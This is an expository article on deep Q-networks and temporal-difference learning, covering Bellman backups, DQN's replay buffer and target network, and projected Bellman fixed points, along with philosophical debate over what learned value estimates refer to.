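# Bootstrapped targets and what a deep Q-network's values refer to

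## Values, rewards and learning from one's own estimates

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards instead of labelled examples. Many of its methods estimate values. A value is a number that stands for the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given situation. The best-known method of this kind is the deep Q-network (DQN), which the London company DeepMind presented in 2013 and improved in 2015. A neural network computes the values from the image on a screen, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest value.

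A DQN learns these values by predicting targets that depend partly on its own output. Each target combines the one reward observed after a move with an estimate of later rewards, which comes from the same network or an older copy of it. Researchers call this bootstrapping. Observed reward can make up very little of each target, which raises the question of what the learned values refer to. The answer is clear when the problem is small enough for a table to store a separate value for each action in each state, so that setting comes first.

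### States, returns and action values

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward for every step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. It is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions that gives either one action for each state or a probability for each action in each state.

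The return is the sum of future rewards, with each later reward shrunk by a further factor of γ:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end. If no single reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 this limit is 100, so a learned value above 100 is wrong whatever the policy.

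The action value of a policy is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following π:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ G | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

The E stands for an average over chance in both the environment and the policy. The optimal value, Q*(s, a), is the highest expected return that any policy can reach after taking action a in state s. The greedy policy looks up the row for the current state in a table of action values and takes the action with the highest entry. If the table holds Q*, this policy is optimal and the agent needs no further planning.

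In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) describes a corridor of three squares with an exit at either end. The agent can move up or down. Entering the bottom exit earns 1 and every other move earns 0. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value of moving down is 1 from the lowest square, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the top one. With γ = 0, only the move into the bottom exit has any value, so the agent has no reason to approach that exit from further away. With γ = 1, moving up and moving down from the middle square are worth the same, because the agent can always turn round and collect the reward later.

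### The Bellman equations

An action value averages over a whole future, yet neighbouring values constrain one another tightly. Any return splits into its first reward and γ times the return from the next state onwards. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation for a policy:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action that π chooses there. In words, the value of a move equals its expected reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next.

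For optimal values the next action is the best available one, so a maximum takes the place of the policy's choice:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation. The best return that the agent can expect from a move is the expected reward for the move plus the discounted best return from wherever the move leads. In a finite MDP with γ below 1, Q* is the only solution, so a table that satisfies the equation in every entry must be Q*. This makes it possible to find Q* without adding up long sequences of rewards. Computing the right-hand side from the current table and writing the result into the left-hand side is called a Bellman backup, or backup for short.

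### Waiting for the return, or estimating it

An agent seldom has the transition probabilities, so it cannot compute these averages and must learn from samples. One way is to play on until the episode ends, add up the discounted rewards that actually arrived, and move the estimate some way towards that sum:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ G − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. This method, called Monte Carlo estimation, uses the whole observed return as its target, which consists only of rewards. If the agent follows π after the first move, the target's expected value is Q^π(s, a) by definition. However, the target is noisy because a long game involves many chance events that each shift the sum, and the agent learns nothing until the game is over.

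Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, replaces the unobserved part of the return with an estimate. After a single transition from s to s′ with reward r, the target is

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

A bootstrapped target is an observed reward plus the discounted current estimate, Q(s′, a′), of the return that follows. The TD error is this target minus the current estimate Q(s, a). The target varies much less from sample to sample than a full return because it includes randomness from only one step, and it can be computed before the episode ends. However, any error in Q(s′, a′) carries over into the target for Q(s, a), so early in training the targets are wrong even on average.

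An agent can also use an intermediate target, collecting n rewards before adding its own estimate with weight γⁿ. With γ = 0.99 and ten observed rewards, that weight is still about 0.90, so a long-horizon agent must collect many more rewards before they outweigh the estimate.

### Q-learning, on-policy and off-policy

The formula r + γQ(s′, a′) does not specify which next action a′ to use. The SARSA algorithm uses the action that the agent will actually take in s′, so its estimates describe the agent's current behaviour, including any random exploratory moves. This is called on-policy learning because the data come from the policy whose value the agent is estimating.

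Q-learning takes the highest-valued next action instead, whether or not the agent goes on to choose it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

If s′ ends the episode, the target is r alone. The maximum over next actions makes the update a sampled version of the Bellman optimality equation, so Q-learning estimates the value of acting optimally even if the agent acts differently. It is therefore off-policy, meaning that its training data can come from a different distribution than the policy it is valuing would produce. Each update needs only (s, a, r, s′), which can come from an exploring agent, an older version of the policy, or the logs of an unrelated system.

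Murphy runs Q-learning on the corridor with η = 1 and every entry starting at zero. In the first episode, only the last move, down from the lowest square, earns a reward, and its value rises from 0 to 1. In the second episode, the step from the middle square to the lowest one earns no reward, but its target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the middle square now has a value of 0.9. In the third episode, the top square gets a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in the same way. After four episodes, all six entries equal their optimal values. Only one of the six moves ever earned a reward, and the other values were learned from estimates.

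### Why bootstrapping is sound in a table

Learning from one's own guesses looks circular, and in a table there is a short argument that the circle is harmless. Take any table Q, however bad, and let e be its largest error, the greatest gap between an entry Q(s, a) and the true Q*(s, a). Now replace every entry with its backup. Since Q* satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, the new error in any one entry is

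E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ] − E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ] = γ E[ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

The reward appears in both terms and cancels, leaving γ times the difference between two maxima. If no number in a list shifts by more than e, the largest cannot shift by more than e, so the new error is at most γe. Each round of backups therefore multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ, and after n rounds the error is at most γⁿ times its original size, which approaches zero as n grows. Mathematicians call an operation with this property a contraction. The same reasoning shows that there is only one solution. A backup leaves every solution unchanged but brings any two different tables closer together, so there cannot be two different solutions.

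The smallest possible case makes the numbers visible. Suppose there is one state and one action, which leads back to the same state and earns a reward of 1 every time, with γ = 0.99. The true value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A backup replaces the current guess v with 1 + 0.99v. Starting from a guess of 0 or from a guess of 500, repeated backups give these values:

| Backups | Starting from 0 | Starting from 500 |
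|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 1 | 1 | 496 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 461.8 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 246.4 |
| 458 | 99.0 | 104.0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, each backup leaves 99% of the previous error, so cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 458 backups (0.99^458 ≈ 0.01). A discount factor near 1 makes the agent far-sighted, but it also slows this process.

At the true value, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, of which 1 comes from reward and 99 from the estimate. Although most of the target comes from the estimate, a wrong estimate does not persist. In the column that starts at 500, the first target is 1 from reward plus 495 from the estimate, and the value falls because discounting removes more from a value that is too high than the reward adds. The two amounts balance only at 100. The discount factor sets the speed of the approach, and the reward and discount factor together determine the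 final value. With a reward of 2 per step, the same procedure from the same starting guesses would converge to 200. For a table, then, the values are anchored to reward, in that the rewards determine them and they change as the true return changes.

Q-learning works with samples, so it moves each entry only part of the way towards a noisy version of the backup. It still provably converges to Q*, even if the agent explores badly, provided that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule so that the noise averages out. The proof needs a separate entry for each pair, so it does not apply when a neural network computes the values from shared weights.

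### The semi-gradient

Games played from pixels have far too many states for a table. The alternative is a function Q_w(s, a) with adjustable weights w, which gives similar values to similar inputs and so can say something about screens that the agent has never met. The Q-learning rule for such a function is

w ← w + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q_w(s′, a′) − Q_w(s, a) ] ∇Q_w(s, a)

where ∇Q_w(s, a) is the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the value of the pair (s, a) fastest. The bracket is the TD error, as before. A table is the special case with one weight per entry.

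This update looks like ordinary gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which moves the weights in the direction that reduces an error. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, derives the rule from the squared difference between target and estimate. The target contains Q_w(s′, a′), which also depends on the weights, so by the chain rule the full gradient includes a term for the target. The derivation drops this term by treating the target as a constant. The update is called a semi-gradient because it accounts only for the effect of the weights on the estimate. Lecture notes from McGill University (2022) credit Barnard (1993) with the observation that bootstrapping methods are not true gradient descent.

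The looping state shows what the missing term would do. Let the value be a single weight w, so that the TD error is 1 + 0.99w − w = 1 − 0.01w. The semi-gradient step is η(1 − 0.01w). The full gradient of half the squared TD error gives a step of 0.01η(1 − 0.01w), which is a hundred times smaller because raising w raises the target almost as much as the estimate. Both rules stop at w = 100. With several states, the full gradient would also move the next state's value towards agreement with the current estimate for the present state, even though the next state's value is supposed to correct that estimate.

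Holding the target still avoids this and is why bootstrapped learning is usually fast. But Murphy points out that the semi-gradient update is not a step downhill on any fixed objective function, so we can't use the usual argument that training must settle because some quantity keeps falling.

### The deep Q-network, 2013 to 2015

Researchers combined TD learning with neural networks long before DeepMind did. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, reached a superhuman level by playing against itself with a small network as its value function. Similar attempts in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Researchers also showed that Q-learning with a nonlinear function could diverge, and most of the field turned to linear functions, which had better convergence guarantees.

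Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) returned to neural networks in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applying one to seven Atari 2600 games. The input was the screen in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels. A single image does not show which way a ball is moving, so the program stacked the last four frames and treated the stack as the state. Two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, fed a layer of 256 units, followed by one output for each legal action. A single pass through the network therefore computed all the action values needed for the maximum in the target.

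To explore, the agent picked a random action with probability ε, and otherwise it took the action with the highest value. The team lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and held it there for the rest of the ten-million-frame run.

Learning directly from play causes two difficulties. Successive frames are nearly identical, whereas gradient methods work best on varied, independent examples. The policy also affects which data the network learns from. If moving left has the highest value, most new frames show the left side of the screen, and a small change in the weights that favours moving right can shift most of them to the right side. Mnih and colleagues feared that this feedback could leave the network stuck or make it diverge. They used a replay buffer, an idea that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces to Lin (1992). The program stored each transition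 (s, a, r, s′) in a memory of the last million frames and trained on random batches of 32 drawn from it. Each experience could then be used in many updates, and each batch mixed the behaviour of many past policies.

Learning from a replay buffer has to be off-policy, because older versions of the agent produced the data. This was one reason Mnih and colleagues chose Q-learning over an on-policy method. The buffer also determines the update weighting, the share of training updates that each state-action pair receives. Under uniform sampling, a pair is updated in proportion to how often it occurs in the buffer, which may differ from how often the greedy policy would encounter it.

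The 2013 paper noted that the targets depend on the network's weights, unlike the labels in supervised learning, which stay fixed from the start. Its algorithm nevertheless computed each target with the current weights, so every update moved the targets as well. The target network arrived two years later, when Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, presented an enlarged system. A target network is an older copy of the network, refreshed now and then, that supplies the bootstrapped part of the target. With w⁻ for the older weights, the loss became

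( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; w⁻) − Q(s, a; w) )²

averaged over transitions from the buffer. The program copied the current weights into w⁻ after a set number of steps and held them still in between. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) counts the target network and the replay buffer as the two important ingredients of the algorithm. During each interval the targets really are constants, and the training resembles ordinary regression towards a fixed set of labels. Across intervals the network is still fitting its own earlier predictions plus one observed reward.

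The 2013 system beat all earlier methods on six of its seven games and a human expert on three. The 2015 system, which had one more convolutional layer, played 49 games with the same settings. It beat the best existing reinforcement learning methods on 43 of them and scored more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. Performance fell when Mnih and colleagues removed the replay buffer or the separate target network. The system still did poorly on games that require long-term planning, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

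Scores differ enormously in scale from one Atari game to another, so during training the 2013 team replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This clipping, which the 2015 system also used, allowed one learning rate to serve all the games, but the 2013 paper acknowledged that it left the agent unable to tell a large reward from a small one. The return that a DQN's values estimate is therefore a discounted count of score increases minus score decreases, so a value of 10 in *Space Invaders* does not mean that the agent expects ten points.

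## What a learned value could be a value of

Reward clipping determines which rewards a DQN's values are about, but a return also depends on what the agent does later, so a value must be defined relative to a policy. Because the network learns from its own estimates, its output might follow those estimates more closely than it follows any return.

### Six candidates in a small example

An agent stands in a lobby with one door, which leads to a room with two levers. Entering the room gives no reward. Pulling the left lever gives a reward of 10, pulling the right lever gives 4, and either pull ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent learns from unclipped rewards. Partway through training, its network assigns a value of 3 to the left lever, 5 to the right lever and 4.5 to entering the room. The replay buffer holds equal numbers of left and right pulls. The 4.5 could be a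 value of at least six different things.

| Candidate | Definition | Value of entering |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the current greedy policy | Expected return if the agent enters and then always takes the action with the highest learned value | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |
| Optimal return, Q* | Highest expected return that any policy can reach after entering | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Return of the policies that filled the buffer | Expected return if the agent enters and then picks each action as often as the buffer's transitions from that state do | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 |
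| Solution of the projected Bellman equation | The value at which the network's best fit to its own bootstrapped targets reproduces itself | Depends on the network |
| The network's own next estimate | Expected bootstrapped target under the current weights | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Nothing | The number only helps to choose actions | No correct value |

The figures 3.6, 9 and 6.3 are all correct expected returns for the same action in the same state, and differ only in which lever the agent pulls afterwards. Writers on Q-learning sometimes take the learned values to be those of the greedy policy and sometimes take them to be Q*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as estimating the values of a policy that is greedy with respect to the current estimates, although the update rule comes from the equation for Q*. When the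 values are stored in a table, this difference disappears by the end of training, because the greedy policy becomes optimal as the estimates approach Q*. The expected return of the policies that filled the replay buffer remains different, because the buffer mixes data from past policies and a DQN never stops making some random moves. If one move in ten were random, the agent in the lobby would occasionally pull the left lever by accident, and entering would earn it 3.87 on average.

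The projected Bellman equation brings in the limits of the network. A function class is the set of all value functions that a given architecture or feature set can express. Suppose that this network cannot tell entering the room from pulling the left lever, so that both must share one value, w. Entering occurs in the buffer twice as often as a left pull, so training settles where w is the weighted average of the two targets:

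w = (2 × 0.9w + 10) / 3

The solution is about 8.33. It is a fixed point, meaning the expected training update leaves it unchanged, but it equals neither the optimal return from the lobby (9) nor the return from the left lever (10).

The learned 4.5 matches only the network's own next estimate. The TD error for entering is therefore zero, and an update on that transition would not change the value.

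### Accuracy, dependence and use

Three tests help to decide between the candidates, and a value can pass one while failing another.

A learned value's accuracy is how close it is to the true expected return, which depends on the policy. The value 6.3 is exactly right for the buffer's policies but 2.7 too low for Q*. Van Hasselt and colleagues used a crude check that doesn't require a stated policy. With clipped rewards and γ = 0.99, they treated any value beyond ±100 as unrealistic. A value within those limits may still be wrong. For example, the 4.5 in the lobby is the return of a policy that pulls the left lever one time in six, which is not the agent's present policy, its past policy or the best policy.

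Dependence means that the value changes as the true return would if the rewards changed. To test for this, an experimenter alters the rewards, repeats the training and compares the change in the value with the change in the return. If the left lever gave a reward of 20 instead of 10, Q* for entering would rise from 9 to 18, while the return of a policy that always pulls the right lever would stay at 3.6. So this test, too, requires specifying the policy whose return is compared.

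A value's use is its role in choosing actions. A DQN takes the action with the highest value, so only the order of the values matters when it chooses.

If a programmer wrote 9 into the table entry for entering and froze it, the entry would be an accurate estimate of Q*. But it would fail on dependence, because it would still be 9 after the left lever's reward doubled. Conversely, a bug can make values inaccurate while they still depend on the rewards. Suppose that in a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, faulty code adds 0.2 to every reward. Q-learning with a table would make every value 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20 too high, but the values would still rise and fall correctly with the real rewards, and the agent would choose the same actions as before.

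An agent can also choose badly with nearly accurate values or well with inaccurate ones. If two actions are truly worth 5.00 and 5.05 and the network values them at 5.04 and 5.01, both estimates are within 0.04 of the truth, but the agent picks the worse action and loses only 0.05. A network that values the left lever at 0.2 and the right at 0.1 is far from both returns but picks the better lever.

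### Values as answers to questions

One way to settle what a value refers to is to define the question it answers before learning starts. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) proposed that a robot store its knowledge as a large collection of learned values, with a separate small learner, called a demon, for each question about the world. A question is defined by a policy to follow, a reward for each state, the probability of stopping on arrival in each state, and a terminal reward collected on stopping. The exact expected return under these four is a general value function, "general" because the reward need not be the reward of the task. For example, with a reward of 1 per move and no terminal reward, the value is the expected number of moves left in a game.

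Sutton and colleagues wrote that such values have "a clear notion of truth grounded in sensorimotor interaction". A learned value is accurate to the extent that it matches the exact one, and they suggest measuring the mismatch by the average squared gap between the two over some distribution of state-action pairs. They concede that one can rarely measure this gap exactly, but for them it is enough that the question of how accurate a value is has an exact answer.

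Discounting by γ is equivalent to a probability of 1 − γ that the episode ends after each step, with a terminal reward of zero. With γ = 0.99, a DQN's output of 10 can therefore be read as a prediction that the agent would collect 10 more clipped rewards on average, net of losses, if the game had a one in a hundred chance of ending after each step.

Sutton and colleagues separate the functions that define the question from those that shape the answer, which are the input features, the policy that generates the data, and a setting for how far back along the agent's path each update reaches. If this division is right, the buffer and the function class help explain why a network produces a particular number, but they do not determine what the number is meant to estimate. The fixed point of 8.33 would then be a poor estimate of a quantity whose correct value is 9.

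The scheme is clearest when the policy is fixed in advance, as it is for what Sutton and colleagues call prediction demons. Their control demons, like Q-learning, estimate the value of the policy that is greedy on their own estimates, so the question changes as the estimates change. In the lobby, the correct answer for entering is 3.6 while the right lever has the higher learned value. When the left lever's learned value passes the right's, the correct answer jumps to 9, though nothing in the room has changed. If the question is about Q* instead, the correct answer stays the same throughout learning.

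A further objection is that the designer supplies the question. The same weights can estimate the value of best play badly and the value of past play well, and the definition of a general value function does not determine which of the two they are estimating. Sutton and colleagues even allow one demon's question to refer to another demon's estimate. For example, one demon might estimate how near the robot is to an obstacle, and another might predict what that estimate will be when the robot reaches the end of a wall.

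A DQN between two refreshes of its target network fits the same form. The question it is trained on ends after one step, with the observed reward followed by a terminal reward of γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; w⁻). The old network's estimate is part of the correct answer to this question, even if it is wrong about the game. The designers care about the return, but the network trains on a long series of one-step questions, and it takes mathematics and experiment to determine whether that series leads to the return.

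### What a prediction error is about

Philosophers of mind look for an account of content that does not rely on a designer's intentions. Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, examined the brain's counterpart of the TD error. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) had described dopamine neurons in monkeys that had learned to expect a reward, such as fruit juice, after a cue. The neurons fired more when juice came without the cue. They also fired more at the cue, but not at the juice that followed it, and they fired less when the expected juice did not arrive. Neuroscientists concluded that the neurons signal the difference between expected and received reward.

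Shea argued that these signals are metarepresentations, meaning they represent something about the content of another representation. His test is whether that content figures in the conditions under which the signal is correct. A commentary with the same title as Shea's paper, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), illustrates the test with a price tag. A remark that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is about the tag but not its content, whereas a remark that the price is lower than last week is about what the tag represents. A prediction error passes the test because it is correct only if the agent's expected reward for an action differs from the feedback by the amount signaled. Shea also gives it imperative content, an instruction to revise the expectation up or down in proportion.

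Shea worked with a simplified model in which the reward follows the action at once, so the feedback comes from the world. In a DQN, most of the feedback is usually another estimate. The TD error for entering the room is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 4.5 = 0. If Shea's analysis carries over, this zero correctly represents that two of the network's estimates agree after accounting for the reward and the discount. It doesn't guarantee that the estimate of 4.5 matches the return, which is 3.6 under the current greedy policy and 9 under the best one.

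The argument also assumes that the expectation already represents an average reward. According to the 2014 commentary, it is clearer that prediction errors are metarepresentational than how reward expectations are structured as representations. Shea's paper thus gives an account of the TD error, but what the value is about needs a separate argument.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor also disputes the account of the error. In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, she argues that prediction errors are evaluations, which have a different function and standard of correctness from representations. She is answering Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection to a related theory of signals, that a receiver wants to know how the world probably is and gains nothing from also learning how much the probabilities have changed. The TD error seems to favour Figdor here. An error of 2 means the same upward revision whether the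 current estimate is 4 or 40, and the update requires no other information from the error. The weights store the current estimate, so even if Figdor is right about the errors, the values could still be representations.

### Causes and functions

Fred Dretske bases his theory of content on information. As Figdor summarises it, a signal carries the information that something is the case only if, given the signal and background knowledge, the probability that it is the case equals 1. Few learned values would meet this condition, because the same output can occur in states with different returns. Later theories require only a reliable statistical connection, which a value trained on estimates can have. In the previous section's corridor, for example, the top square's value traced back to the exit's reward through two other estimates.

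But correlation does little to narrow down what a value refers to. Across the states of a game, the greedy policy's return and Q* usually rise and fall together, and both may also correlate with how many lives are left or how crowded the screen is. Dretske's condition is too strict, because a signal that guarantees what it is about can never be false. Under that condition, a value that is too high would not be an error. Theories of this kind usually appeal to learning or evolved function to allow for mistakes.

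The network's own estimates are the immediate cause of a bootstrapped value, but an analogy from de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, suggests that the value need not be about them. A signal from the retina updates the brain's representation of depth, but the representation is about the distance of an object, not about the retina. De Font-Reaulx argues that reward signals in animals are likewise evidence about a deeper quantity that the mind estimates, which he calls basic value. He grants that in standard reinforcement learning the reward is both the teaching signal and the thing the agent optimises, but the distinction between teaching signal and subject matter also applies to a bootstrapped target.

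The analogy requires an unbiased signal. De Font-Reaulx shows that a table of values still converges to the right quantity under that condition, but that the result fails if the signal is systematically misleading. Clipped rewards are a biased guide to the score, because 10 points and 200 points both count as 1. If a DQN's values were estimates of points, many would be badly wrong, but they might be quite accurate as estimates of clipped return.

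In Ruth Millikan's theory, teleosemantics, a signal's content depends on what the signal is for. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) explains the theory with a sender, a receiver and a signal that passes between them. The receiver has a proper function, which is an effect that led some process of selection to preserve it. Its success depends on a state of the world that it cannot observe, so it acts on the signal. If the signal improves its success, there must be some relation between the signal and the state, and this relation is the signal's descriptive content. The signal also has directive content, which is the effect the signal should help to bring about. Selection need not involve genes. For example, a trained rat's disposition to press a lever has lever-pressing as its function because food followed earlier presses and reinforced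 the disposition.

In a DQN, the sender would be the network and the receiver would be the rule that takes the action with the highest value. Two selection processes shaped the network, and they suggest different answers about what its values refer to. Gradient descent changes the weights to bring estimates closer to their bootstrapped targets, which would make the values about the network's next estimates. The engineers kept the design because it earned high scores, which would make the values about returns. Pain and Mann, writing about the brain, face a similar choice between minimising prediction error and representing the world accurately, and they reply that the two amount to the same thing in the long run.

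The reply holds for Q-learning in a table, where only Q* makes every expected TD error zero. It fails for the network that gives entering and the left lever one shared value. When that value is 8.33, the target for entering is 7.5, so the error for entering is −0.83, and the error for the left lever is +1.67. Left pulls are half as common as entries, so the updates cancel, and training stops with both errors remaining and the value of entering wrong.

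Teleosemantics may also imply that the values do not represent numbers. In a reply to critics, Shea says that correct representation explains successful behaviour and misrepresentation explains failure. The agent whose values are all 20 too high succeeds as often as one with perfect values, so its success is explained by the order of its values and not their size. The values would then represent that one action is better than another, but would represent no amounts.

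Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) partly take this view in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*. They hold that value estimates represent expected outcomes, but should be judged by how much reward they help to gain and not by how well they describe the world. Others would not call a state this simple a representation at all. Artiga (2024) describes an ongoing dispute between liberal accounts, which apply the term even to firing patterns in the light-sensitive cells of the eye, and stricter ones, which keep it closer to cases such as beliefs, desires and perceptions. On a stricter account, a learned value might be only a cause of action.

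But an agent uses more than the order of values within a single state. The network that values the left lever at 0.2 and the right lever at 0.1 chooses perfectly inside the room. Suppose the lobby also has a second door that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the agent has learned that value correctly. The bootstrapped target for entering the room is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the agent takes the second door and gives up a return of 9. To choose well in the lobby, it needs the values in the room to be on the same scale as the reward at the second door.

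## What temporal-difference learning settles on when values are approximated

The value of 8.33 in the lobby came from a network that gave two actions the same value. Such compromises arise whenever a function class cannot express the true values. Theorists understand them best when the policy is fixed, because the true values then stay the same during training.

With a fixed policy π it is simplest to value states instead of actions. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π throughout, and it obeys its own Bellman equation:

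V^π(s) = E[ r + γ V^π(s′) ]

A linear approximation describes each state by a short list of numbers, its features φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on, and multiplies each feature by an adjustable weight:

V_w(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Learning changes the weights while the features stay fixed. When there are fewer features than states, most value functions cannot be represented exactly, usually including the true one.

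### Backing up, then projecting

Write TV for the backup of a value function V:

(TV)(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Even if V belongs to the function class, TV usually does not, so the best a learner can do is to store the closest member of the class. Projection is the operation that finds this closest member. How close two functions are depends on the update weighting, written d(s) for state s. The projection of a function g, written Πg, is the V_w that minimises

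Σ d(s) [ g(s) − V_w(s) ]²

summed over all states. The projected Bellman equation combines the two operations:

V_w = Π T V_w

A solution is a value function that equals the best fit, within its class, to its own bootstrapped targets.

TD learning never computes TV or Π, yet it can only stop at a solution of this equation. For linear features the gradient of V_w(s) is the feature list φ(s), so the average semi-gradient update is proportional to

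Σ d(s) φ(s) [ (TV_w)(s) − V_w(s) ]

At a fixed point this sum is zero for every feature. Regression towards fixed labels g stops under the same condition, with g(s) in place of (TV_w)(s). The fixed-point weights are therefore the ones regression would return with TV_w as its labels. Lee and Lim (2026) prove in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that the two sets of solutions are identical for Q-learning. When each state has only one action, their result reduces to the fixed-policy case.

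Regression towards the true values would stop somewhere else, at the weights for which

Σ d(s) φ(s) [ V^π(s) − V_w(s) ] = 0

The two conditions differ only in their labels, TV_w or V^π, and these labels differ because V_w gives the wrong values for the next states. The limited function class causes this gap, not the semi-gradient. According to *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026), when the class contains every smooth function and the training data cover every state, the points where semi-gradient learning can stop are exactly the solutions of the Bellman equation. For γ below 1, the only solution is the true value function.

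### Two states and one weight

A small example shows how far apart the two stopping points can be. State A always leads to state B with a reward of 0, and B always leads back to A with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the true values satisfy V(A) = 0.9 V(B) and V(B) = 1 + 0.9 V(A), so V(A) ≈ 4.74 and V(B) ≈ 5.26. The function class has a single weight w and assigns the value w to A and 2w to B. No w is right for both states, because the true values are nearly equal and the class makes B's value twice A's. The agent spends half its time in each state, so on-policy updates weight them equally.

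The best fit to the true values is

w = (4.74 + 2 × 5.26) / 5 = 3.05

which values A at 3.05 and B at 6.11. To find the fixed point, suppose the current weight is w. The target for A is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w and the target for B is 1 + 0.9w. The best fit to these two targets is

(1.8w + 2(1 + 0.9w)) / 5 = 0.4 + 0.72w

Each round of backing up and projecting therefore replaces w with 0.4 + 0.72w. The only weight this leaves unchanged is 0.4/0.28 = 1.43, so the learned values are 1.43 for A and 2.86 for B, both far too low.

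A learner that starts at the best fit, w = 3.05, moves away from it. The target for A is 5.49, well above its estimate, and the target for B is 3.75, well below its estimate of 6.11. An error at B moves the weight twice as much as an equal error at A, because B's feature is 2. The weight therefore falls to 2.60, 2.27 and 2.03 in successive rounds, and after 16 rounds it is within 0.01 of 1.43. This happens because B's target uses the estimate for A. A's true value is 90% of B's, but in this class it is always half of B's, so B's target includes too little of the future reward.

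The root-mean-square error relative to the true values is 1.33 for the best fit and 2.89 for the fixed point, which is 2.17 times as large.

The fixed point does scale with reward. If the reward at B doubles, so does the fixed point, and if both rewards are 0, the weight shrinks to 0 from any starting guess. But if the reward of 1 moves from B's transition to A's, the true value of A rises from 4.74 to 5.26, because its reward comes one step sooner. The fixed point becomes 1/1.4 = 0.71, so the learned value of A falls by half. Although the rewards alone determine the learned values, A's learned value moves in the opposite direction from the return it is supposed to predict. The best fit's value for A also falls, but only from 3.05 to 2.95.

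### Why on-policy learning converges

In the example, each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 0.72. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved a general convergence result for on-policy learning with linear features, where the learner updates along one endless sequence of states generated by the policy. If the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule, no feature is a linear combination of the others, and the environment meets mild conditions, the weights converge with probability one to the unique solution of the projected Bellman equation. Earlier proofs mostly covered values stored in tables, and for general linear features Dayan had shown only convergence on average, a weaker result.

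The argument for tables, which tracked the largest error in any entry, fails here because projection can increase that error. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy instead measured the size of a function f by

‖f‖² = Σ d(s) f(s)²

where d(s) is the share of time that the policy spends in state s in the long run. Now take two value functions that differ by f and back up both. The rewards cancel, and the new difference at state s is γ times the average of f over the states that can follow s. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. The squared size of the new difference is therefore at most γ² times the average of f(s′)², where s comes from the long-run distribution and s′ is its successor.

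The next step requires on-policy weighting. If s comes from the policy's long-run distribution, then so does s′, because that distribution is by definition unchanged by a further step. The average of f(s′)² is therefore ‖f‖², so the backup multiplies the size of the difference by at most γ. Projection doesn't increase it, because a best fit under the weighting d never increases distances measured with d. Backing up and then projecting is therefore a contraction, and repeating the two steps converges to a single fixed point from any starting point.

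With any other weighting of updates, transitions can lead mostly to states that have little weight under d, and a backup can then increase the difference. In the two-state example, w would grow without limit if nearly all updates were made at A.

The same measure of distance limits the error at the fixed point. Write V̂ for the fixed point. The gap between V^π and V̂ has two parts at right angles to each other. One is the gap between V^π and its best fit ΠV^π, which no member of the class can remove. The other lies inside the class, between ΠV^π and V̂. Since V^π = TV^π and V̂ = ΠTV̂, this second part equals Π(TV^π − TV̂), and its size is at most γ‖V^π − V̂‖. By Pythagoras,

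‖V^π − V̂‖² ≤ ‖V^π − ΠV^π‖² + γ² ‖V^π − V̂‖²

and rearranging gives

‖V^π − V̂‖ ≤ ‖V^π − ΠV^π‖ / √(1 − γ²)

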